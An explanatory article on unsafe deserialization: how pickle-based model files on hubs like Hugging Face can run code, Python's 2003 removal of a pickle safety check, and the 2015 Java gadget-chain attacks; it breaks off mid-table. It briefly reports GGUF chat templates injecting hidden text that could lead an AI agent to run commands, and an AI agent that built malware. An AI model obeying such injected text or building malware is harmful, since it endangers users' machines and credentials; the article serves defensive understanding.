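# Model files that run code: unsafe deserialization from Java and Python to AI model hubs

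## What a model file contains and how loading one can run code

Unsafe deserialization is a weakness in programs that turn stored bytes back into working objects. In a program with this weakness, the bytes can determine which code runs during the rebuilding, so whoever wrote the file can briefly control the computer that opens it. The weakness became notorious in 2015, when researchers showed that many widely used Java servers had it. It affects artificial intelligence because people share trained models as files, and pickle, the Python format that was long the default for those files, has the weakness by design.

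### What a model consists of on disk

A trained model is mostly numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. A model can have millions or billions of weights, stored on disk in large arrays called tensors. A language model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes.

To use the numbers in a model's tensors, a program also needs the architecture, meaning the sequence of calculations in which each tensor takes part, and a settings file that records details such as the number of layers. A language model also needs a tokenizer, the table the program uses to split text into pieces and replace each piece with a number. Chat models add a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. All this is usually stored as a folder of several files. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues,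 2024) sorts fifteen file formats by what they store. Some hold the architecture and weights together, while others hold only the weights, so the loading program has to get the architecture from somewhere else.

Training a large model from scratch takes more money and hardware than most engineers have, so they download a model that somebody else trained and use it as it is or train it a little further on their own data. They usually download it from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face has been the main hub worldwide since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). In July 2024 Zhao and colleagues counted about 752,000 models there and 41,000 on the next largest hub. On 26 November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face (*GGUF LLM Models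 with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Huang gave these figures when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that regulators had not yet cleared the purchase as of 4 December 2026.

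Very few of the three million models on Hugging Face are widely downloaded. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's own summer report, 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day, far more than any staff could read through. A malicious file under an unknown name reaches almost nobody, so attackers have a reason to imitate a well-known model's name or take over a trusted account.

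Users can often load a model with one line of code. They give a library function the model's name, and it downloads and opens the files in a single step, even if the files come from a stranger.

### Serialization and the pickle machine

A running program holds a model as a web of objects in memory, each pointing to others by address. Those addresses are no longer valid once the program stops. To save the model or send it to someone, the program has to turn the objects into a string of bytes, a step called serialization. In deserialization, another program, perhaps on another machine, reads the bytes and rebuilds the objects.

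A format for simple data can describe the values directly. JSON, a common text format, does this for numbers, strings, lists and a few other types. But a Python program can contain objects of any class, including classes the programmer defined, and a fixed list of types cannot cover them all. Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, handles these objects by storing instructions for making each one instead of a description of it.

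A pickle file is therefore a program in a very small language. The software that runs it, the pickle machine, reads the instructions in order and keeps its working material on a stack, a pile of values to which it adds, and from which it takes, only at the top. When it reaches the stop instruction, it hands back whatever lies on top of the pile as the finished object. Most instructions do nothing more than put a plain value on the stack or rearrange what is there. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, group the ones that matter for security into three kinds:

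- **Import.** The machine looks up a function or class by name in the Python software installed on the computer and puts it on the stack. A function or class that a program can call in this way is a *callable*.
- **Invoke.** The machine takes a callable and its stored arguments off the stack, calls it, and puts the result back.
- **Alter.** The machine changes an object that already exists, by setting its attributes or by adding entries to a list or dictionary.

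A calendar date shows the first two at work. Suppose a program has saved the date 20 July 1969. In slightly simplified form, the file holds these instructions:

| Instruction | What lies on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Import the class `date` from the module `datetime` | the `date` class |
| Put the numbers 1969, 7 and 20 on the stack | the `date` class, 1969, 7, 20 |
| Bundle the three numbers into one set of arguments | the `date` class, (1969, 7, 20) |
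| Call the class with those arguments | a date object for 20 July 1969 |
| Stop | the machine hands the date object to the program |

(Python in fact packs the year, month and day into four bytes and passes the class that one value. The mechanism is the same.)

The file stores the name of something that can make a date and the numbers to give it, not the date itself. A model object usually needs the altering step too. The machine creates an empty object of the model's class, then alters it by setting its attributes, such as the layers and their tensors, from a stored dictionary.

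The program that saves a pickle file determines the instructions in it. A class can define a special method that returns a function and a set of arguments, and pickle writes both into the file to rebuild an object of that class. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, give the example of a tensor class whose method returns a function that reads weights from a named file. When the pickle file is loaded, the pickle machine calls whatever function it specifies. Library authors can therefore save almost any object without changes to pickle, but the loading program can identify the functions it will call only by reading the file.

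### Why the format sets no limit on what a file can call

The import instruction takes a name as plain text, and the pickle machine looks it up among everything the local Python installation can import. That includes the date class, but also the standard functions for deleting files, opening network connections and passing commands to the operating system. The format doesn't mark which callables are suitable for rebuilding data, and Python's developers removed an early safety check in 2003. A file that calls a dangerous function has the same structure as the date file, and every instruction in it is valid.

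Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle can refer only to functions and classes already on the machine and cannot define new ones. This restriction offers little protection, because Python includes functions that run text as a program, and a pickle can contain as much text as its author likes.

The call is harder to catch because it happens while the machine is still reading the file, before the program that asked for the model has received anything to check. The same file can then build a working model, so the user may see exactly what they expected. Kellas and colleagues date the public warnings about this to 2011. An archived Python Wiki page, *Pickle*, gives "Of course not" as the answer to "Should I use Pickle?"

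### How the main formats compare

Model file formats can be usefully divided into executable formats, whose normal loading process can call functions named in the file, and data-only formats, which describe values and cannot name code to run. Pickle is the clearest example of an executable format. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to build models, adopted pickle early, and a PyTorch file is typically an archive with a pickle inside.

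HDF5 is a general container for scientific data that Keras, a library for building neural networks, adopted for its models. SavedModel belongs to TensorFlow, Google's framework. ONNX is used to move models between frameworks. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer format for weights. A safetensors file contains a list of names and shapes followed by the raw numbers. GGUF, released in August 2023, packs what a language model needs to run on a personal computer into a single file. The ratings in the table below are based on Zhao and colleagues and Kellas and colleagues, and on Düzgün for the attacks on GGUF.

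| Format | What the file holds | Can loading run code by design? | Known real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch files with pickle | Weights, often architecture too | Yes, unless a restricted loader refuses the callables that the file names | Yes; almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle |
| Keras HDF5 | Architecture and weights | In part: a "Lambda" layer can hold stored Python code | Few at most on Hugging Face, given pickle's share |
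| TensorFlow SavedModel | Architecture and weights | In part: custom operators can run code in particular settings | None observed by 2025 |
| ONNX | Architecture and weights | Not normally; some operations are open to abuse in particular settings | None observed by 2025 |
| Safetensors | Weights only | No | None known through the file itself |
| GGUF | Weights, settings, chat template | No, though the program running the model also runs the template, in a restricted engine | Yes, found in November 2026: templates that add hidden text to the conversation |

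The middle rows are less certain than the top one. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues knew of no way to inject code through ONNX. A year later, Kellas and colleagues listed it with SavedModel among the formats with operations that an attacker could abuse. Both can be right if the danger depends on the software around the file, but "none observed" does not mean "safe". The absence of attacks is probably due in part to attackers having little reason to work on a harder format while pickle was available.

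Zhao and colleagues attribute this pattern to a tension between flexibility and security. The more kinds of object a format can rebuild, the more it must let the file control what happens during loading. Storing numbers requires almost no such control. Storing an architecture requires more, because it may include a new kind of layer that no existing format describes, and the easy way to save that layer is to save code. This is how Keras came to have Lambda layers. A weights-only format avoids the problem by not storing the architecture, which must then come from somewhere else.

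Pickle is becoming less common, but it is hard to tell how quickly from the two available measurements. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at all Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Qin and colleagues used nearly the same threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The gap between these figures overstates the decline because the first includes older models and the second covers only new ones. Even after converting a model to safetensors, developers often leave the pickle version in the repository so that older software can still load it.

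A user cannot always tell from a file's name whether it contains pickle, because several file endings are shared by formats with and without it. Qin and colleagues examined 1,266 files that had suspicious endings and for which Hugging Face showed no valid scan result. They found that 685 contained pickle and 580 did not need it, and they could not open the remaining file.

### Three routes to harm

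A malicious model can get its code onto a machine in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Pickle is the main example of code that runs by design when a file is loaded, and the Lambda layer in Keras is another. The loader works as intended, so there is no error to correct. Maintainers can only restrict what the loader will call, inspect files before loading them, or move to another format.

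**A bug in the parser.** Every format needs a parser, the code that reads the file, and parsers contain mistakes. For example, if a parser written in C uses a length declared in the file without checking it, a crafted file can make it write past the end of the memory allocated for the data. In bad cases, an attacker can use this overflow to run code, even if the format contains no instructions. The article *pickle marshal security* quotes Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, warning about marshal, a lower-level Python format whose parser nobody had carefully checked for such errors: "Remember the first time someone broke into a system through a malicious JPEG?" A JPEG contains only data, and the fault was in the program that decoded it.

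Developers can fix a bug of this kind without changing the format, so existing files keep working. Python's developers, for example, fixed a crash in marshal's reader in version 2.5. Safetensors and GGUF could in principle be attacked this way too, as any format could, though a simple format leaves less room for mistakes in its parser.

A model with an unusual architecture often comes with its own Python files, and the settings file tells the loading library to use them. If the user permits it, the library runs those files like any other program, whatever format the weights are in. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a November 2026 case, uncovered by the security company JFrog, in which the Python files stole credentials before the library had read any weights. A second upload from the same account had no weights and drew no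 warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Datasets have had the same problem. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024, a dataset on Hugging Face could include a loading script, and the standard function for fetching the dataset ran that script by default.

The malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in the same month do not clearly fit any of the three. Their chat templates ran as intended, within a restricted engine, and added text that the user never saw. This caused harm only if a person, or an AI agent with command-line access, then ran the command that the text led to.

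A model can also misbehave because of how someone trained it, for instance by giving wrong answers whenever a secret phrase appears. A safe file format does not prevent this separate problem, because the fault is in the weights.

### What an attacker gains

Code that runs during loading has the same rights as the person or service that loaded the model, so it can read the same data and connect to the same systems. Most of the payloads that researchers have found in uploaded models are familiar types. Kellas and colleagues list programs that collect details about the system, programs that steal credentials, and reverse shells, which open a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker, who can then type commands on that machine. Zhao and colleagues also found payloads that steal passwords saved in browsers.

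The machines that load models are also better targets than most. They often hold a company's training data, which may include customer records or unpublished research, and the keys to the cloud storage that holds the rest. Many have graphics processors that are expensive to rent, which an intruder can use for tasks such as mining cryptocurrency. Some companies also keep an internal copy of a hub for all their engineers, so one malicious file can reach many machines from a source the engineers trust.

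Hub credentials may be the most useful thing for an attacker to find. An attacker who steals a developer's access token can upload files under that developer's name, and Zhao and colleagues point out that users generally trust well-known contributors and seldom check what they download from them.

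## Python's pickle and the safety check removed in 2003

Until 2003, Python's pickle loader refused to call functions that nobody had marked as safe. Python's developers removed this check for security reasons that later attacks have partly confirmed, and pickle now calls whatever function a file names.

### How the check worked

In Python 2.2, released in late 2001, the pickle loader called a function only if it was in a registry of safe callables or had an attribute named `__safe_for_unpickling__` with a true value. Otherwise, the loader stopped with an error. This allowlist blocked every function that programmers had not marked as safe. Section 3.14.6 of the Python manual, *Security*, gives deleting a file as an example of a call that the check would prevent.

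Ordinary classes were exempt from the safety check, so a pickle could create an object of almost any class on the machine, and some classes run code when a program creates or discards an object. Programmers could guard against this by replacing the part of the loader that looks up names with a version that returned only classes they had approved. The manual said of this method, "If this sounds like a hack, you're right." The same page warns against unpickling (loading a pickle) from a dubious source such as a network connection, but immediately adds that "you can defend against this" with a customised loader, which a hurried programmer could easily have read as permission to load such pickles.

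The page was still an improvement on the older manual, which pointed out that pickle cannot store compiled code and concluded that this at least kept Trojan horses out. In October 2001 the programmer Paul Rubin objected that loading a pickle can do damage before the loader returns. Tim Peters, one of Python's developers, opened a bug report about it, and the discussion in *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (Peters, 2003) ran for a year and a half. Real cases soon came up. Python's own cookie module unpickled the cookies that browsers sent to a website, even though any visitor can edit a cookie. Pyro, a library for calling functions on other machines, unpickled what arrived over the network.

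The developers disagreed about whether this was a bug. Jeremy Hylton argued that pickle was not designed to load untrusted data and that Rubin was therefore asking for a new feature. Barry Warsaw suggested a switch that would stop the loader from creating objects of arbitrary classes, but he rewrote the documentation for Python 2.2 instead and postponed changes to the code.

People still wanted to share pickles. In July 2002 a developer posted a question, *examples of a safe Unpickler?*, about an application whose users would email pickled files to each other and download them from websites. The files would hold only simple data, but XML, a text format, was too slow. The same month, Epler (2002) published a demonstration of a pickle that made older versions of Python open a file for writing. Epler believed version 2.2 did not have the problem.

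### The decision of January 2003

The proposal to remove the check began as an aside in *new features for 2.3?*, a message that Python's creator, van Rossum (2003), sent to the developers' mailing list on 6 January 2003. He suggested a more compact version of the pickle format and added that he would also like to drop the check "and all other pseudo security features", because unpickling data from an untrusted source was "insane".

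Other developers pressed him on this the next day. Van Rossum replied that he had not written pickle with safety in mind and doubted anyone had ever seriously looked for holes in it. He said there might be accidental holes, where the code failed to check for bad data, or conceptual ones that only a redesign could fix.

One subscriber then asked for a standard loader that would accept only built-in types such as numbers and lists. Van Rossum refused because he did not think anyone could prove such a loader safe. He argued that making sure pickle was safe would mean validating the entire Python interpreter, including all the hidden hooks that let a program inspect its own objects. He recommended a purpose-built format for untrusted data, one that "OBVIOUSLY cannot be used to hack into your system".

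Meanwhile, Dickenson (2003) reported in *ZEO Server Security (long)* that ZEO, the network server for a database that many Zope websites used, unpickled data from its clients in several places, so any client could take over the server. When van Rossum (2003) was asked whether the new pickle format would take account of such problems, he answered in *Support for graceful ZODB Class renaming* that it would, by removing the safety flag.

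On 28 January he deleted the check, in a change logged under his account name as gvanrossum (2003), *python/dist/src/Lib pickle.py,1.117,1.118*. The formal case for doing so came afterwards. Three days later he and Peters started a Python Enhancement Proposal, the kind of design document in which Python's developers set out a change to the language. Most of *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003) concerns file size. In its opening example, a small object shrinks from 86 bytes to 35. A short section on security gives the reasons for dropping the check:

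- Nobody had done the extensive audit needed to show that an untrusted pickle could not run unwanted code.
- Bugs in the Python 2.2 loader made the check easy to get around.
- On the internet, it is better to know that a protocol is insecure than to trust one that nobody has thoroughly examined.

Van Rossum and Peters replaced the check with a warning: "Do not unpickle data received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source." They also applied it to earlier versions of Python. In a second change on 28 January, gvanrossum (2003), *python/dist/src/Lib pickletools.py,1.19,1.20*, van Rossum added documentation that gives a further reason, missing from the proposal: no use case justified the effort of a proper analysis.

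The change reached users in July 2003 with Python 2.3. Python's developers wrote in the release notes that they had "ripped out" the unaudited code. They also abandoned rexec, Python's sandbox for running untrusted programs, because programs could use newer language features to break out of it. In 2001, Rubin had mentioned rexec as possibly the only place where it might be safe to load a stranger's pickle.

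### How well the argument holds up

Van Rossum and Peters were right about the bugs. According to the notes in Van Rossum's change, the standard loader in Python 2.2 mishandled two of the object-creating instructions. For one, it checked only whether the safety attribute existed, so a callable explicitly marked unsafe would pass. For the other, it checked nothing. The faster C version of the loader tested both properly. Developers could have fixed these two mistakes quickly, so on their own they are a weak reason to give up on checking.

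The doubt about conceptual holes is more serious, and *Sour Pickles*, by the security researcher Slaviero (2011), supported it. The paper showed that a pickle could escape a customised loader that permitted only four of Python's built-in functions. None of the four looks especially dangerous, but together they let a pickle reach the original, unrestricted loader. Slaviero's advice was to "either trust completely or discard". A short allowlist is therefore not automatically safe, because its safety depends on everything the permitted functions can reach.

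The argument is weaker as a case against all restriction, because false security and known insecurity were not the only choices. Several people had asked for a third, a loader that refuses to look up any names and rebuilds only plain data. Van Rossum's objection about validating the whole interpreter applies to a loader that can call functions by name, but it seems to apply much less to one that cannot. When a developer said he already used a plain-data loader and thought it safe, van Rossum replied "Sure" and remarked that one might as well create one's own format. An ordinary bug in the loader could still have caused harm, but van Rossum considered the same risk fixable in marshal, Python's lower-level format.

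The means of restricting pickle did survive. Peters pointed out in February 2003 that every import the loader makes still passes through a single method, and a programmer who replaces that method decides what a pickle can import. The restricted loaders that machine-learning libraries adopted many years later rest on the same idea. But Python left the work to each programmer, and the manual became vaguer about what it was for. By version 2.4 the old "Security" page had become Python's *3.14.6 Subclassing Unpicklers*. (Java's maintainers eventually took a different path and built filtering into the language's own deserializer.)

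The "better to know" argument also depends on people knowing the risk. The programmer who calls pickle may have read the warning, but someone who installs that programmer's application, or loads a model through a library that uses pickle internally, has no particular reason to open the pickle manual. Removing the check made Python's developers more honest, but it also left the job of judging each file to people further and further removed from the format. The judgement that no use case justified an audit was perhaps reasonable in 2003, but it was based on the uses of the time, and nobody on the mailing list was thinking of files that millions of strangers would download.

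### The attacks of 2011 and the manual's warnings

Kellas and colleagues date the public warnings about pickle to 2011, though the discussions above are up to ten years older. In 2011, researchers went further by publishing practical attacks and looking for vulnerable software.

In March 2011 the programmer Nelson Elhage published *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* on the blog Made of Bugs. The post describes a project he had stumbled on, whose server accepted pickles over the network as login tokens. The tokens carried a cryptographic signature, but the server verified it only after unpickling the token, when any hostile code would already have run. Few of the friends Elhage asked realised how easy the attack was, despite the prominent warning in the manual.

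The work Slaviero presented at the Black Hat security conference that August grew out of an earlier investigation by his company, SensePost, into web caches that their owners had left open to the internet. Websites store temporary data in these caches for speed. Apart from fragments of web pages, the most common format in them was serialized Python, according to SensePost's *Playing with Python Pickle #1*. Anyone could modify some of the caches, including ones belonging to the American broadcaster PBS. An intruder who changed a stored pickle could make the web server run code the next time it read the cache.

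Slaviero also searched public Python code for programs that unpickled outside data. He looked only for obvious flaws, so the search gives no rate, but it turned up several:

| Software | How untrusted data reached pickle |
|---|---|
| Peach, a tool for security testing | Its network agent unpickled messages before checking the password |
| PyTables, a library for scientific datasets | It sometimes unpickled the title that a user gave to a new table |
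| Various applications | They read pickles from shared temporary folders that other users could write to |

Peach's author knew about the problem. PyTables is more worrying, because nothing in its documentation suggested to developers that a table's title could run code. SensePost's *BlackHat 2011 Presentation* (2011) also lists peer-to-peer software and a flaw in Red Hat's version of Linux among the demonstrated targets. Slaviero had met developers who did not know of the danger, and others who knew but did not believe that anyone could alter their pickles.

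Python's developers made the manual's warning about pickle blunter and more prominent over the years. In the Python 3.1 manual, the warning that pickle "is not intended to be secure" came after a long comparison with marshal. By version 3.1.4, they had moved it up to follow the opening paragraph. The blog post *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* (2014) quotes a version without the word "intended". The current warning, in the Python 3.14 manual, states in bold type that the module "is not secure" and adds that a malicious pickle can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling".

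The manual now also suggests using JSON for untrusted data, or signing pickles with hmac. With hmac, the writer and reader share a secret key, which lets the reader detect any change to the file. This works for a company that stores pickles and reads them back later, if its programs check the signature before loading, which Elhage's server did not do. It does little for someone who downloads a model from a stranger, because the two share no key. Even a valid signature shows only who made the file, and that person may be the attacker.

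### Why machine learning adopted pickle anyway

PyTorch came out in early 2017, when the warning was more than thirteen years old. Its developers built its save function on pickle. Users of scikit-learn, a popular library for older methods such as decision trees, saved their models with pickle too, or with a tool based on it.

Pickle was attractive mainly because it saves almost any object in one line of code, whether a scikit-learn model with hundreds of nested decision trees or a PyTorch model with a newly invented type of layer. It also needs no schema (an advance description of the data), as Batchelder (2020) points out in *Pickle's nine flaws*, although he lists insecurity as the first flaw. Unlike JSON, pickle can record that two parts of an object share the same data, which suits the many language models that use one tensor in both their first and last layers. Python's developers guarantee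 that new versions of Python can read old pickles, so a researcher can expect to open last year's experiments.

The choice also fitted the rule that van Rossum had given in 2003: "Pickles are fine as long as you trust the data source." A researcher who reloads a half-trained model they saved earlier is their own data source, and a colleague in the same laboratory is nearly as safe. In the early years most model files were probably shared no further than that, so pickle was a sensible format for them.

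No single event ended this arrangement, but it had clearly broken down by about 2019, when Hugging Face became the main hub and people began routinely loading strangers' files. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), Sultanik and colleagues were the first to point out what pickle's popularity meant for the security of machine learning. In 2021 they released fickling, a tool for inspecting pickled models.

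By then pickle was hard to replace. *PickleFuzzer* cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used pickle in 2023, and a count in which monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Many of these repositories also offered a safetensors version, so people must have loaded fewer pickles than the download figures suggest. Kellas and colleagues attribute pickle's persistence partly to the dominance of PyTorch, whose users stay with the format they know. Among popular repositories created in the year to June 2026, Qin and colleagues found pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular pickle-based model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

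## The Java deserialization attacks of 2015 and the repairs that followed

Java's built-in serialization gives the writer of a file less power than pickle does, because the data cannot name an arbitrary function for the program to call. In 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could still use it to take over many of the servers that ran companies' Java applications. Java is therefore a useful test of whether limiting what a file can name makes a format safe.

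### How Java rebuilds an object

A Java program consists of classes. Each class describes one kind of object, with fields that hold its data and methods, or functions, that work on the data. When Java serializes an object, it writes the name of the class and the contents of the fields, but not the methods. The fields can include further objects. The program that later reads the bytes looks for a class of that name in its own installed software, makes an object of that class and fills in the fields.

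Some classes need to do more than this. A lookup table, for instance, may have to recompute where each entry belongs. A programmer can give such a class a special method to do this, and Java calls it automatically while rebuilding the object.

A Java file can trigger only these special methods, and only in classes declared serializable. But whoever writes the file chooses which of those classes Java rebuilds and what goes into their fields. An attacker can even choose a class the application never uses. As Sayar, Bartel and colleagues (2022) point out in *An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities*, the class only has to be somewhere Java can load it. A developer who installs a large library for one small function also installs every serializable class in it.

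Java's strict type system did not prevent these attacks, though many developers trusted it to protect them. A program that expects a customer record stops with an error if it receives any other object. But Eckenfels and Gregory, two members of Apache Commons, a project that maintains free Java libraries, explain that the program checks the type only after the object is finished, and by then the special methods have already run.

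### Gadget chains

Few serializable classes will run an attacker's command on their own, so an attacker combines several into a gadget chain. The chain is a sequence of harmless-looking pieces of installed code, called gadgets, that together do what the attacker wants when crafted data triggers them in order.

The chain starts with a class whose special method uses an object stored in one of its fields, perhaps by looking up an entry in it. The class's author expected that object to be an ordinary table. The attacker substitutes a different kind of object, which accepts the same call but handles it by calling a method on another object that the attacker has placed in its fields. Each class in the chain handles its data as its author intended. The last is usually a flexible class written to call whichever method its fields specify, and the attacker's data specifies one that passes a command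 to the operating system. The 19 public attacks that Sayar and colleagues studied used between 7 and 19 gadgets each.

All the code that runs comes from software the victim installed, not from the attacker, and none of it needs to contain a bug in the usual sense.

Stefan Esser, a German security researcher who also worked on the programming language PHP, had already developed this method for PHP. His slides for the Black Hat conference, *Utilizing Code Reuse/ROP in PHP Application Exploits* (Esser, 2010), began with return-oriented programming, in which attackers who cannot inject their own machine code string together fragments already in memory. That technique does not work at the level of PHP, but attackers can chain together a program's existing methods instead. Objects in modern programs routinely call methods of other objects stored in their properties (fields), and an attacker who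 controls the serialized data can set every property, including private ones. The chain starts with one of the methods that PHP calls automatically when it restores or discards an object. Esser called this property-oriented programming. He found PHP developers using the deserializer on cookies and hidden form fields, unaware that it could run code.

### The disclosures of 2015

Java programmers had some warning too. Terse Systems' *Closing the Open Door of Java Object Serialization* cites two 2010 blog posts in which Sami Koivu argued that Java serialization was too complex and too powerful for a program to check data safely while deserializing it. Individual flaws had also been reported, though not many. Sayar and colleagues found 104 entries on Java deserialization in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, of which 79 date from 2015 to 2020 and at most 25 are earlier.

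On 28 January 2015 Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence gave a talk on deserialization in Java, Python and Ruby at AppSecCali, a security conference in California. On their page for the talk they also presented ysoserial, a tool that wraps a command of the user's choice in a ready-made gadget chain, and described the chains with Esser's term, property-oriented programming. Finding a chain takes long study of other people's libraries, but an attacker with ysoserial needed only a server that deserialized outside data and had one of the right libraries installed.

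Those libraries were common and included Groovy, Spring and Apache's Commons Collections. Groovy's maintainers fixed their part of the problem that year, according to InfoQ's *Remotely Exploitable Java Zero Day Exploits through Deserialization*. Otherwise little happened for nine months. CIO's *Thousands of Java applications vulnerable to nine-month-old remote code execution exploit* suggests that many people thought the problem was for application developers, not library authors, to solve. Bambenek (2015), writing in *ICYMI* for the security training organisation SANS, said the flaw lacked press coverage because it was complicated to explain and "doesn't have a logo".

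Java deserialization attacks drew attention on 6 November 2015, when Stephen Breen, a consultant who writes as breenmachine (2015), published *What Do WebLogic, WebSphere, JBoss, Jenkins, OpenNMS, and Your Application Have in Common?* on the FoxGlove Security blog. WebLogic, WebSphere and JBoss are application servers, which companies use to run Java applications. Jenkins builds and tests programs automatically, and OpenNMS monitors networks. ADTmag (2015) reported that Breen and a colleague, Justin Kennedy, had written working attacks on all five. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Vulnerability In Java Commons Library Leads To Hundreds of Insecure Applications*, none of the five had received a patch since the January talk.

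This time vendors reacted within days. Oracle, which makes WebLogic, published instructions for temporary protection on 10 November and began work on a patch. CloudBees, one of the main sponsors of Jenkins, told users to switch off the software's remote command service at once. Terse Systems reports that a security company had counted 645 attacks from 503 internet addresses by 3 December.

Nobody knew how many applications were open to attack. The FoxGlove researchers found about 1,300 public projects on GitHub that mentioned Commons Collections, but the search missed private company software, and having the library installed does not by itself make a program vulnerable. Opinions differed on who could reach the vulnerable servers. Bambenek noted that the published attacks had to start from the local network unless the owner had made configuration mistakes. The Terse Systems post describes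 a similar first reaction, that nobody should expose a management port to the internet, but concludes that this reaction was wrong. Attackers often get into one office laptop with a phishing email and then attack the servers from inside the firewall, where encrypted connections do not help because the laptop is a trusted machine.

### The ransom attack in San Francisco

On Friday 25 November 2016, an attacker used ransomware, which keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays, against the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency and demanded 100 bitcoins, then worth about $73,000. The agency said the attack mainly affected about 900 office computers. As a precaution, it switched off the ticket machines and fare gates in its metro stations until Sunday morning. It restored most of the computers from backups and, as Fortune (2016) reported, "never considered paying the ransom".

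A security researcher then broke into the attacker's email account by guessing the answer to a secret question, and passed messages and server files to the journalist behind KrebsOnSecurity (2016). The attacker had been scanning large parts of the internet for vulnerable machines. Alex Holden, a security expert who examined the files, said the attacker most often used a "weblogic unserialize exploit", aimed especially at Oracle products. One victim that had paid 20 bitcoins asked how to fix the vulnerability. The attacker sent a link to an Oracle advisory of November 2015 and told the victim to install the patch before going back online. The attacker's bitcoin wallets had received at least $140,000 in ransoms since August, mostly from American manufacturing and construction firms.

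These files are good evidence that a criminal was still making money from the WebLogic flaw a year after Oracle had dealt with it, but they do not establish how the attacker got into the transit agency. An Ars Technica report, reposted by l33tdawg (2016) as *Muni system hacker hit others by scanning for year-old Java vulnerability*, said that the attacker "apparently" came in through WebLogic, while the agency denied any outside breach of its network. Sayar and colleagues list the case as a Java deserialization attack on 2,000 computers, without mentioning the uncertainty or the agency's denial.

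### The dispute over blame

Eckenfels and Gregory blamed applications that deserialize data from untrusted sources, some of them before the user has logged in. Many people instead thought Commons Collections needed fixing, because the best-known chains of 2015 used that library. Eckenfels and Gregory also explained that Apache was slow to start on a fix because Frohoff and Lawrence had not alerted the library's maintainers. Frohoff and Lawrence had thought this unnecessary, since removing the known gadgets would only start "a Whack-a-Mole game". Apache Commons confirms that its security team did not hear about either disclosure in advance.

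Carsten Eiram of Risk Based Security took Apache's side in the CIO report, saying that developers should understand the libraries they use and validate what they pass to them. Joshua Corman of the software company Sonatype thought the danger came from combining the flexible class in Commons Collections with serialization, though neither was bad in itself.

Apache's argument is right about the cause, since gadgets pose no danger to an application that never deserializes untrusted data. It is less convincing about who could have prevented the attacks. Eckenfels and Gregory concede that a developer may be unable to restrict deserialization when a framework or an application server performs it. Terse Systems adds that the code may be deep inside another library, and found 678,489 mentions on GitHub of the Java class that performs deserialization.

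Apache hardened Commons Collections even though it did not regard the library as the vulnerable part. Version 3.2.2 does not deserialize the dangerous classes unless the user turns on a setting, and in version 4.1 those classes are no longer serializable. For the same reason, Apache did not register a CVE for the library, and the CVE catalogue instead has entries for WebLogic and JBoss. Eckenfels and Gregory warned that installing the new version would not make an application safe, because other gadgets were already known.

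### How gadgets appear and disappear

Sayar and colleagues later measured how hard it is to stop these attacks one by one. They took 19 public attacks from ysoserial and collected 1,410 versions of the 14 libraries the attacks use, along with 147 versions of Java. For each attack, they generated a malicious file and had a small victim program deserialize it. They repeated this for every version of Java and every version of each library, changing one library at a time, for a total of 256,515 runs.

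The tool's documentation names only one or two vulnerable versions of each library. The runs turned up 615 others that contained gadgets, 135 of them versions of a single library, Vaadin's server. To find out where the gadgets had come from, Sayar and colleagues compared the first version in which an attack worked with the version just before it:

| What the developers had changed | Number of libraries |
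|---|---|
| Added a class | 8 |
| Declared an existing class serializable | 3 |
| Added a method | 2 |
| Made a private class public | 1 |

Anyone reviewing these routine changes would have had little reason to think about security. In version 3.1 of Commons Collections, the developers made one kind of table serializable, which completed a gadget chain and left the library usable for attacks from 2004 to 2015. Java's own standard library had gadgets too. In one release of Java 7, a class that encountered invalid data during rebuilding returned without raising an error, so the process continued. A later release made the class raise an error, which stopped the attack.

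By the time of the study, the maintainers of 8 of the 14 libraries had removed a gadget. Removal took from two months to more than a decade, and almost six years on average. Some removals were accidental, as when Clojure's maintainers took out a package for unrelated reasons and broke a chain. Popularity did not speed up removal, as Commons Collections shows.

Sayar and colleagues do not treat the slow pace as negligence, because a gadget is not itself a vulnerability. Their study shows that an ordinary library update can introduce new gadgets into an application whose own code has not changed. They worked only with attacks that were already public, so their results cannot show how many gadgets remain undiscovered.

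### Denylists and filters

The obvious quick repair is a denylist of the classes used in known attacks. This is weak because, as the study of gadgets shows, nobody has a complete list of usable classes, and any list can go out of date with the next library update. Four days after Breen's post, people on the Commons Collections bug tracker had already named three more classes as candidates. Bruce Mayhew, a researcher at Sonatype, told CIO that others, "probably both good and bad guys", were surely searching common components for more.

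Vendors used denylists anyway. Sayar and colleagues manually reviewed their 104 catalogue entries and found that 95 described real deserialization flaws, in 77 applications. They could identify the repair for 58 of the flaws. Most of the others were in software whose code is not public.

| Repair | Flaws |
|---|---|
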